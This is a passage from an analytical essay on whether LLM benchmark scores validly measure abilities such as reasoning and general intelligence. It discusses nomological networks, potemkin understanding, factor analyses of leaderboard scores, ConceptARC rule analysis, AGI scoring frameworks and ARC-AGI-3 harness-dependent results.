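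Expert review often takes less time than following models through months of real work to see whether their scores predict anything, so it is a sensible first step. The screening in 2024 removed many bad problems before anyone relied on them. But good reviewing takes more than a few minutes per question. The developers who screened SWE-bench made about 5,100 judgements and still let at least 82 flawed problems through.

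We agree with defenders of expert judgement that these audits do not discredit it, since most of the auditing was itself expert review, done better. The SWE-bench Verified audit used six engineers per problem instead of three, and the engineers who checked SWE-Bench Pro formed their own opinion before they consulted the automated analysis. But the auditors also had help that the first reviewers lacked, including models' attempts at the problems and AI systems that could check hundreds of items in detail. More review without such help may not have been enough, since the mathematicians who gave FrontierMath a second review found only a fraction of the errors that a later review found.

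The developers of the 40-item reasoning test could combine the two kinds of evidence with little extra work. Judges would read all 40 items and ask what was missing. They would then check whether the language model's answers to the four items it got wrong were as good as those in the key. To check the 36 it got right, they could write new series, analogies and syllogisms of the same difficulty. If the model's score fell sharply, some of the original items were probably in its training data. If it did just as well, memorization would be unlikely to explain its score, but the developers would still have to find out how it solved the items.

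## Do language models have the abilities that benchmarks name?

Suppose the developers of the reasoning test have corrected every faulty item, and the model scores 36 again on 40 new ones. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that such a score does not yet justify saying that the model can reason. He wants researchers to return to Cronbach and Meehl's approach, first stating how reasoning relates to other abilities and then checking that models' scores follow that pattern.

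The philosopher Freiesleben thinks that Borsboom's causal account is too strict, because it requires an attribute that exists inside the model and causes its scores. Reasoning in people plausibly depends on biological and cognitive mechanisms, but it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have this attribute, beyond giving the answers that people who reason would give. A causal theorist also cannot equate a model's reasoning with its performance on reasoning tasks, because performance on one task does not cause performance on another. A strict follower of Borsboom could conclude that we should stop ascribing abilities to models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talk of abilities can help people describe and predict what models do.

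He has the opposite complaint about Messick and Kane, which is that their approach gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical attributes usually need the support of a nomological network.

Borsboom objected that psychology's networks are too thin to single out one attribute. Freiesleben replies that these networks are thin partly because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can easily give a model another benchmark. More tests would rule out more rival descriptions of what a benchmark measures, but two abilities could still have much the same correlations with everything else.

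### A network for reasoning

Freiesleben would start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which he says is widely regarded as the best-supported account of human cognitive abilities. The theory has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning, processing speed and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). The top level is the general factor g, which accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities. Psychologists can use g to summarise those correlations without deciding whether it is real.

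A benchmark developer would then follow four steps:

1. State the network. For example, reasoning is a weighted combination of certain tasks, correlates positively with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Check that its items represent the task, that models have not seen them, and that scores agree with those on other benchmarks of the same task.
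3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and calculate how it correlates with the other abilities across many models.
4. If the correlations do not fit the network, revise the benchmarks or the network.

The 40-item test would become three short benchmarks, and its developers would also need tests of working memory and emotional intelligence. They would have to test many models, because they cannot calculate a correlation from one model's score of 36 points.

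One of these predictions is doubtful even for people, since Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews found that emotional intelligence scores correlated moderately with cognitive ability. The same correlation in models might count as a resemblance to people, although it would be a failure according to Freiesleben's diagram.

### Moving a human theory to machines

CHC is a theory of human abilities, and Freiesleben admits that applying it to models is a "non-trivial assumption". He defends it as a starting point because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense, so the technical meaning should stay close to that. He allows that the right network for models may differ.

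But by his own account, changing the network changes what the word means. If researchers revised the network to fit language models, readers would still understand "reasoning" in the old sense, and the researchers would lose their original reason for using CHC.

Freiesleben also advises researchers to suspect the benchmark first when scores and theory conflict. This is sensible because auditors have found many errors in benchmarks. However, if developers rewrote a benchmark whenever models departed from the human pattern of correlations, they would end up with benchmarks chosen to make models look human. They need evidence other than the correlations that a benchmark is flawed, such as a wrong answer key.

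A model with excellent reasoning and very poor working memory would not necessarily conflict with the theory, though Freiesleben says it would create a mismatch. A correlation describes differences among test-takers. Suppose every model reasoned far better than people and had a far worse memory. The models that reasoned best might still have the best memories of the group, and the correlation would then be as positive as it is in people. The network would fit, although no person has that combination of abilities.

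We should therefore distinguish three conclusions that someone might draw from the reasoning test:

- **The model does the tasks.** It would solve most new series, analogies and syllogisms of these kinds.
- **The scores cohere.** Models that do well on one kind of item do well on the others, and on tests of whatever else reasoning should go with.
- **The model has an ability like the human one.** Something in it produces the answers much as reasoning does in people, so we can expect it to succeed and fail roughly where a person would.

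A nomological network is a way to investigate coherence. Freiesleben says that coherence would provide "partial justification" for describing models in terms from human psychology, which is about right. But someone who lets a model check contracts because it "reasons well" usually relies on the model having an ability like human reasoning.

### Passing a test without understanding

When a person passes a good exam, we infer that she understands the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference works for people and how it could fail for models. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but it works because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways, and examiners write questions to catch those misunderstandings.

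Their formal version starts with the set X of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation f gives each string a 1 if it counts as a correct use of the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

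In words, any person who gets the keystone questions right has understood the concept.

A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people who get this wrong either believe the pattern is 5-8-5 or think any three-line poem is a haiku. We could then test people by asking whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku. Both groups would say yes, so anyone who said no must know the correct pattern. But suppose a model calls a poem a haiku only if it has an even number of letters, and this poem has an odd number. The model would also say no, so it would pass without knowing what a haiku is, even though the test works for people.

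Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages. The model agrees with f* on every keystone question, but its interpretation is not f*. If F_l is the set of interpretations that models can have, human keystones are a valid test of models when F_l = F_h. A slightly weaker condition would be enough, namely that every misunderstanding found in models is also found in people.

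The same problem could affect the reasoning test. If people who fail at syllogisms tend to accept any believable conclusion, the developers can catch them by including valid conclusions that sound absurd. These items might not catch a model that fails in a way no person does.

To find out whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

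| Task | Example | Reported "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a missing section | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the classification rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes the rate look worse than it is. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme. Adding some correct classifications to the keystone helped only a little, so a slightly longer exam would not have solved the problem.

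Nine models also wrote examples and non-examples of the concepts, then classified what they had written. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, ranging from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In another check, the models made up new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, wrote right and slightly wrong answers to them, and marked those answers. The marks were wrong in about 31% of cases.

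Across the nine models, the two sets of published results have a correlation of about −0.5, so models that did badly on one check tended to do well on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was among the worst at classifying its own examples and the best at marking its own answers. If both checks measured how well models understand concepts, models that did badly on one should also do badly on the other. Nine models are too few to conclude much, but there is no convergent evidence that the two checks measure the same thing.

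The argument about keystones is stronger than the experiments. Under the formal definition, one wrong answer shows that a model lacks the correct interpretation, but a person who understands haikus can still miscount syllables. To show that models fail in ways that people do not, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues instead offer examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make. They also measured failure rates on models that newer ones have since replaced. The argument still applies to new models, because anyone who gives a model a human exam assumes something about how models go wrong.

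Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same source. But they doubt that the score shows how well the model would do on different tasks, which are the ones most users care about.

### What models' scores have in common

Several researchers have looked for abilities in language models by applying factor analysis to benchmark scores, as psychologists do with people's test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, reviews two such studies. In one of them, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their factor model fitted the data badly by the usual standards, as they expected with so few language models.

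In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried something close to what Freiesleben recommends. Using scores from 591 models, they assigned benchmark tasks to abilities from CHC, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor behind every score and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The general factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability", accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

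This is evidence against applying CHC to language models unchanged, but it is not decisive. Ilić and Gignac matched tasks to abilities by reading task descriptions, and nobody had designed those tasks to measure CHC abilities. The benchmarks may have measured those abilities poorly, as Freiesleben would suspect.

Kearns thinks the general factor largely reflects the models' size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The models on the leaderboard he used range from under one billion parameters to more than 140 billion, and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. Researchers describe this pattern with equations called scaling laws. Size is a design feature with no counterpart in human populations, and when it raises every score, researchers using factor analysis can mistake it for an ability.

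According to Kearns, researchers who start from scaling laws make a different mistake by not accounting for measurement error. In 2024, for example, Ruan and colleagues summarised models' scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. This method has no term for measurement error, so if a confusing instruction lowers models' scores on one benchmark, their estimated ability falls too. A factor model can attribute the drop to that benchmark instead.

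Kearns combined the two approaches in what he calls the structured capabilities model. In the notation used for the reflective model, it can be written as

η_kj = w_k·log(n_j) + u_kj

y_ij = Σ_k λ_ik·η_kj + ε_ij

In the first equation, model j's level of ability k depends on its number of parameters, n_j, and on other things, u_kj. In the second, the model's score on task i depends on its abilities and on error. Size can therefore affect scores only through the abilities.

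The score y is not the raw percentage. Performance rises slowly at first as models grow, then quickly, and then levels off near the maximum. To straighten this curve, Kearns transformed the share of correct answers b, using the share c that a model would get by guessing:

y = log((b − c) / (1 − b))

On a task with two options, c is 0.5. A model that answers 75% of items correctly scores log(0.25/0.25) = 0. At 90% it scores 1.4, and at 95% it scores 2.2. The increase in score from 90% to 95% is therefore more than half as large as the increase from 75% to 90%.

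### Kearns's results

Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, including judging formal fallacies, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025.

Models that score well on one task tend to score well on others. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns controlled for model size. So size explains part of the correlation, and something else that differs between the models explains the rest.

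The case that the general factor is an illusion is weaker. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, and Kearns's model did not, which he attributes to including size. But he also fitted a version that transformed the scores and left size out:

| Version | Transformed scores | Size included | Variation explained by the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | No | No | 72%, 16% |
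| Transformed scores only | Yes | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The percentages are shares of the variation that the factors jointly explain. Transforming the scores removes the dominant factor, and adding size changes almost nothing. Adding size improves the two statistics that balance fit against complexity but slightly worsens the other measures of fit.

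A factor can also correlate with model size and still be an ability. Older children outscore younger ones on most tests, but this does not make reasoning merely a proxy for age. Kearns's own equations allow larger models to score higher because they have more of the abilities. In the ordinary analysis, size accounted for just under half the variation in the dominant factor.

Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a new task. He left out one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and worked out how those abilities related to scores on the missing task in the weakest 80% of language models. He used that relationship to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his statistical model, 1.47 for the method based on principal components, and 3.56 for model size alone.

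Both sets of ability estimates predicted scores far better than size did, which is good evidence that scores on one task help predict scores on others. The evidence that Kearns's model beats the rival method is less convincing. It won on 12 of the 19 tasks, but coin tosses would produce at least 12 wins about 18% of the time, and one task about sequences of events accounts for roughly 70% of its total advantage. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant.

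The factors are also hard to match to abilities. One of the three large factors is linked to logical deduction and formal fallacies, but even more strongly to spotting sarcasm and to a task about humorous names. A psychologist would not normally call that combination "reasoning". Kearns does not claim that the factors cause the scores, and warns against importing CHC wholesale. As with people, many small processes or skills that develop together might produce the same correlations.

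Models are also hard to treat as a population, because companies may release only the ones that test well and the strongest models change from year to year. Ilić and Gignac dropped all but 591 of their 3,862 entries, partly because many were redundant. Correlations across thousands of leaderboard entries may partly reflect which models people chose to submit.

### Starting from the demands of the task

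Factor analysis starts from scores, and researchers then have to guess what the factors mean. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead starts by rating what each item requires on 18 scales, each with a written rubric. As *Scales++* (2025) describes the procedure, GPT-4o rates every item from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural science. Researchers compare the ratings with a model's successes and failures to profile its abilities, and then predict how it will do on new items.

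This resembles Stenner and Smith's idea that someone who understands an ability should be able to predict how hard a task will be. It also uses expert judgement of content, here from a language model, to make predictions that can fail, which Rossiter never did.

Suppose a model solves nearly all items rated 2 for the logical reasoning they require and about half of those rated 4. If an unfamiliar legal puzzle is rated 4 and makes no other unusual demands, we should expect the model to have a roughly even chance of solving it. We could not predict this from a total score alone, such as 36 out of 40.

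Three of the scales cover features that have little to do with ability: how long an item is, how hard it is to guess, and how unusual it is. The series 1, 4, 9, 16, for example, would get a low rating for unusualness, since it is so common that a model might simply remember it. *General Scales* reports that these three features account for an important part of what makes success predictable. So accurate prediction does not by itself show that a model has the abilities on the other scales. Researchers would have to show that those scales improve on predictions made from the three features alone.

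### Human questionnaires in models

If models had the same attributes as people, test items whose answers correlate in people should also correlate in models. Researchers can test this by checking for measurement invariance, with humans as one group and models as the other. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems, reports that a questionnaire for the Big Five personality traits fails such a check. It concludes that researchers cannot interpret a model's score as they would a person's, though the result does not prove that models have no personality.

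One response is to write a questionnaire for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) began with 240 items and kept 100, which formed five factors. The results were excellent by some standards, with coefficient alpha above 0.93 for every factor and nearly the same factors in both halves of the data. None of the five factors correlated significantly with the Big Five after correcting for multiple comparisons.

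But a statistical model that fixed the factors in advance fitted poorly, scoring 0.53 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The items were either direct questions or short scenarios. The two formats ranked the 25 language models in unrelated orders even when they were meant to measure the same trait, with an average correlation of −0.07. Campbell and Fiske would have called this a failure of convergent validity. A factor can evidently be stable in language models and still depend on question format.

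These findings are about personality, and a test with right answers may have fewer of these problems, but the developers of the reasoning test would still have to check whether it does.

### Right answers and the rules behind them

Researchers can also ask how a model arrived at its answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the leading models at the time. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, and had to state the rule as well as produce the answer.

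With access to programming tools, o3 got 76% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got in an earlier study. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule used the intended idea. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least common digits, put them in numerical order and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it doesn't depend on position in the row.

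Gemini and o3 gave a wrong or unintended rule for about 27% of their correct answers, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Scores on these puzzles therefore overstate how often a model has grasped the intended idea.

The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from these figures. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, and might have used odd numerical rules too if they had seen digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, but point out that earlier researchers had treated high scores on this same digit format as evidence of humanlike reasoning.

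A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. In more than 90% of the cases that the researchers examined, the grid matched the stated rule, even when the grid was wrong, which makes it less likely that the models invented their explanations afterwards. However, when the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases, so a model may use the intended idea in one run and a numerical coincidence in another.

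Scores can also understate what a model has grasped. Given pictures instead of digits, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often seems to have found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to solve instead of one. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. The team chose open models partly so that others could reproduce the results, and the strongest commercial systems of 2026 may do better.

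If the model's successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles, so it seems to find a usable rule for some of them. Missing one grid doesn't prove that it lacked the rule, because a solver who knew the rule but had a 10% chance of slipping on each grid would complete only 35% of the puzzles. We can't tell whether 23% is unlike human performance without the same figure for people.

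Mondorf and colleagues also trained a tiny network, with 18 million parameters, on these puzzles alone. With 24 examples of each puzzle, it got 77% of the grids right and all ten grids right in 58% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models. The comparison is unequal, because the language models saw only three examples. But it shows that a high score on a set of tasks need not imply much about other abilities, since this network couldn't, for example, find a contradiction in a lease.

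### Looking inside the model

Freiesleben says it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning. Defenders of the causal account can reply that researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace which internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour. If one part produced success on series, analogies and syllogisms alike, the model would have an attribute that causes its scores, as Borsboom requires.

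Freiesleben answers that the successes so far concern narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, or how models add numbers. Only a robust link between internal structures and something as broad as reasoning would persuade him.

Mondorf and colleagues found some evidence that Qwen3.5-27B represents something that different puzzles have in common beyond their appearance. They recorded the model's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's examples. They then compared the activity for a puzzle with that for two others, one that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one that required a different operation. In the middle layers, the activity was more similar for the two puzzles with the same operation 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike.

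The model's representations don't quite match the concepts the test's designers had in mind. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by the benchmark's concepts, such as "inside and outside", the figure was only 64.5%. Designers who assumed that success on those puzzles came from a grasp of containment would have misdescribed what the model represents most prominently.

Mondorf and colleagues point out that this evidence is also only correlational, because the model may not use these patterns to find its answers. They suggest changing the model's internal activity to resemble that of another operation and checking whether the model starts to perform that operation. Such experiments are much easier to do on a language model than on a person, which is a reason not to give up on the causal account as early as Freiesleben does.

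The developers of the reasoning test could likewise look for activity inside the model that is common to series, analogies and syllogisms, suppress it, and test the model again. If its scores fell on all three but not on vocabulary, that would be better evidence of a single ability than any correlation. They would still need to compare the model's mistakes with Ana's before saying that it has the same ability as she does.

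## Can general intelligence in AI be settled by a definition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with about the same range of mental abilities as a person. Whether such a system exists is a broader question than whether a model can reason. Much of the dispute is about what the term means, so several groups have started with a definition and built a measurement on it, as Rossiter would have recommended.

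### Ten domains, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. To measure this, they took ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, made each worth 10 points out of 100, and scored two OpenAI models.

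| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has smaller parts. Reasoning, for example, includes 4 points for induction (finding a rule) and 2 for deduction, so a model that solved every series, analogy and syllogism on the 40-item test could earn at most 6 of the 100 points.

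Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and they leave people to judge, using the best tests available, whether a system can do the tasks. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the questions, but they accept that different graders may give the same system different scores.

### What the human theory contributes

The theory comes from over a century of factor analysis of people's test scores, so it is a good guide to what a broad test should cover. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on this literature. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several kinds of AGI definition, credits this definition with a precise standard, the well-educated adult, but says it leaves open whether a system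 qualifies if it performs only when someone prompts it.

But the theory does not determine the ten domains. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 authors, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. McGrew's list also has a single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, which the AGI score counts as two domains. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept it as one and given the nine resulting domains equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61 instead of 57 without any change in what it can do.

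The theory also does not imply that the domains matter equally. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to reward breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable.

The measure also seems stricter than the definition. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested, including calculus and musical judgement, and many well-educated adults have not. If Ana has forgotten her calculus, she scores below 100, even though the scale is supposed to put people like her at the top. Rossiter's method would catch this mismatch, because finding it only requires comparing the tasks with the definition.

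The definition would be less help with another claim in the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether AI systems have the abilities that underlie human performance, and they warn that models often compensate for a weakness with a strength. For example, a model may seem to remember last week's conversation because its software feeds the whole transcript back to it. They do not count this as long-term memory. To apply that rule, a grader needs to know how the system produced its answer, and the definition cannot provide that information.

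### Two systems that average 90

The AGI score is a formative index because the domain scores make up the total. Suppose one system scores 90% in all ten domains, while another scores 100% in nine and 0% in long-term memory storage.

steady: (10 × 90) / 10 = 90

forgetful: (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

Both averages are correct, since each system's ten scores add up to 900. But a law firm that hears only "90" may predict that either system can handle a dispute lasting six weeks. That could well be true of the steady system, but it would be false of the forgetful one, which would begin every morning with no memory of the client. If the firm only needed one-page letters translated, the forgetful system might be the better choice.

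Hendrycks and colleagues discuss almost this case, a system with a score of 90 and no memory storage. They say it would suffer from "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) goes further and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. He considers the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but says it treats intelligence as a "flat checklist".

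Other rules for combining the same scores give quite different results:

| Rule | Steady system | Forgetful system |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90 | 90 |
| Memory storage counts for 5% | 90 | 95 |
| Memory storage counts for 20% | 90 | 80 |
| Geometric mean (tenth root of the product) | 90 | 0 |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the arithmetic mean with a measure based on coherence. However, a rule that penalizes gaps can hide progress. The geometric mean, for example, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, despite the progress between them.

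Evidence could help choose between these rules. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If that is right, a system's lowest score should predict its performance on long, varied jobs better than its average score does. Researchers could check this, and if it were true, the simple average would be a poor summary of such a mind.

### A profile without a total

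*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, lists ten faculties and has no overall score. Its list differs a good deal from the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Both include reasoning and memory, but DeepMind's adds attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). It leaves out speed, which is worth 10 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, because speed depends partly on hardware.

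Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting what percentage of those adults a system outscores on each faculty. Many of the tests do not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build them.

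Even a profile can lead to mistaken conclusions. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately. But suppose people's scores follow bell curves and any two faculties correlate at 0.5. Then a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outscore only one person in 11 on all ten, because the other ten people would each be above the median on at least one faculty.

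The framework's most useful feature is that its creators treat the list of ten faculties as a hypothesis. They predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of them will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do, and they admit that researchers still have to demonstrate these connections. If systems with poor metacognition did everything people do, that would be a reason to remove metacognition from the list.

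### One number from many benchmarks

Epoch AI doesn't define general intelligence at all. Its Capabilities Index estimates one number for each model from the results of existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which keeps scores between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

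Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 should score σ(−1.6), or 17%, and GPT-5 should score σ(2.6), or 93%.

The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched these scores. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take. The scale is arbitrary and is set by two fixed points, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

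Unlike the AGI score, this is close to a reflective model, because it uses one unobserved number, capability, to account for all of an AI model's scores. It fits fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Capability also predicts an AI model's time horizon, a measure of how long a task it can complete, with an R² of 0.85.

Ho and colleagues don't think this shows that models have a single general ability. They assumed for simplicity that capability is a single number, but write that this is "of course not the case". Claude models are exceptions that support this view, since they did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Another analysis of essentially the same data found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

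A good fit would be weak evidence even without the exceptions. Suppose we tested the vocabulary of children aged 4 to 16, measured how far they could throw a ball, and recorded their shoe sizes. A single "growth score" would predict all three quite well, because older children know more words, throw farther and have bigger feet, but this wouldn't show that one ability produces all three. AI models were also released over several years, and the newer ones have generally had more computing power and better training. Comparing models of similar age and size would be a stricter test.

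The index also gives benchmarks different weights, although nobody chose them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double that benchmark's influence. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. These are reasons to be cautious about what the number means, but it can still be useful for tracking progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the index can combine many benchmarks because it is not tied to any outside quantity, but that this also makes it harder to interpret.

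### A test whose makers withhold the label

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a system can acquire the skill through enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of this idea. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system's ability to learn every skill people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do.

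ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan moves. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. It compares the number of actions an AI takes with the median for people who completed the same level.

Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two leading models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Even with its reasoning setting at "none",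 it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it.

Chollet's definition doesn't settle which figure to use, because it doesn't specify whether we are measuring the model alone or the model with its software. The case for 99.9% is that people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model should be able to as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large gain from these features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The case for 62.7% is that every company's model gets the same software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

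Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, since that is what people use. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. We think both scores are legitimate as long as people say which one they mean. The score with the adapter is useful for choosing a product, and the standard one for comparing models.

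OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but was "not claiming that it is AGI". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who spoke only of "human parity on the benchmark".

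ARC Prize's position is consistent. Its definition covers any skill a human can acquire, while the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, test only a small range of skills. A system that fails at them therefore doesn't meet the definition, but one that succeeds may still lack other skills the definition requires. ARC Prize also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

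ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so that expectation was wrong, at least for these games.

If ARC Prize responds to every passed test with a harder one and never states what would be enough, no result could justify calling a system AGI. Rigdon and colleagues criticised Rossiter because no evidence could count against his measures, and a definition of AGI that no evidence could satisfy would have the opposite problem. ARC Prize could avoid this by stating in advance which set of results would persuade it.

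### Settling the term by agreement

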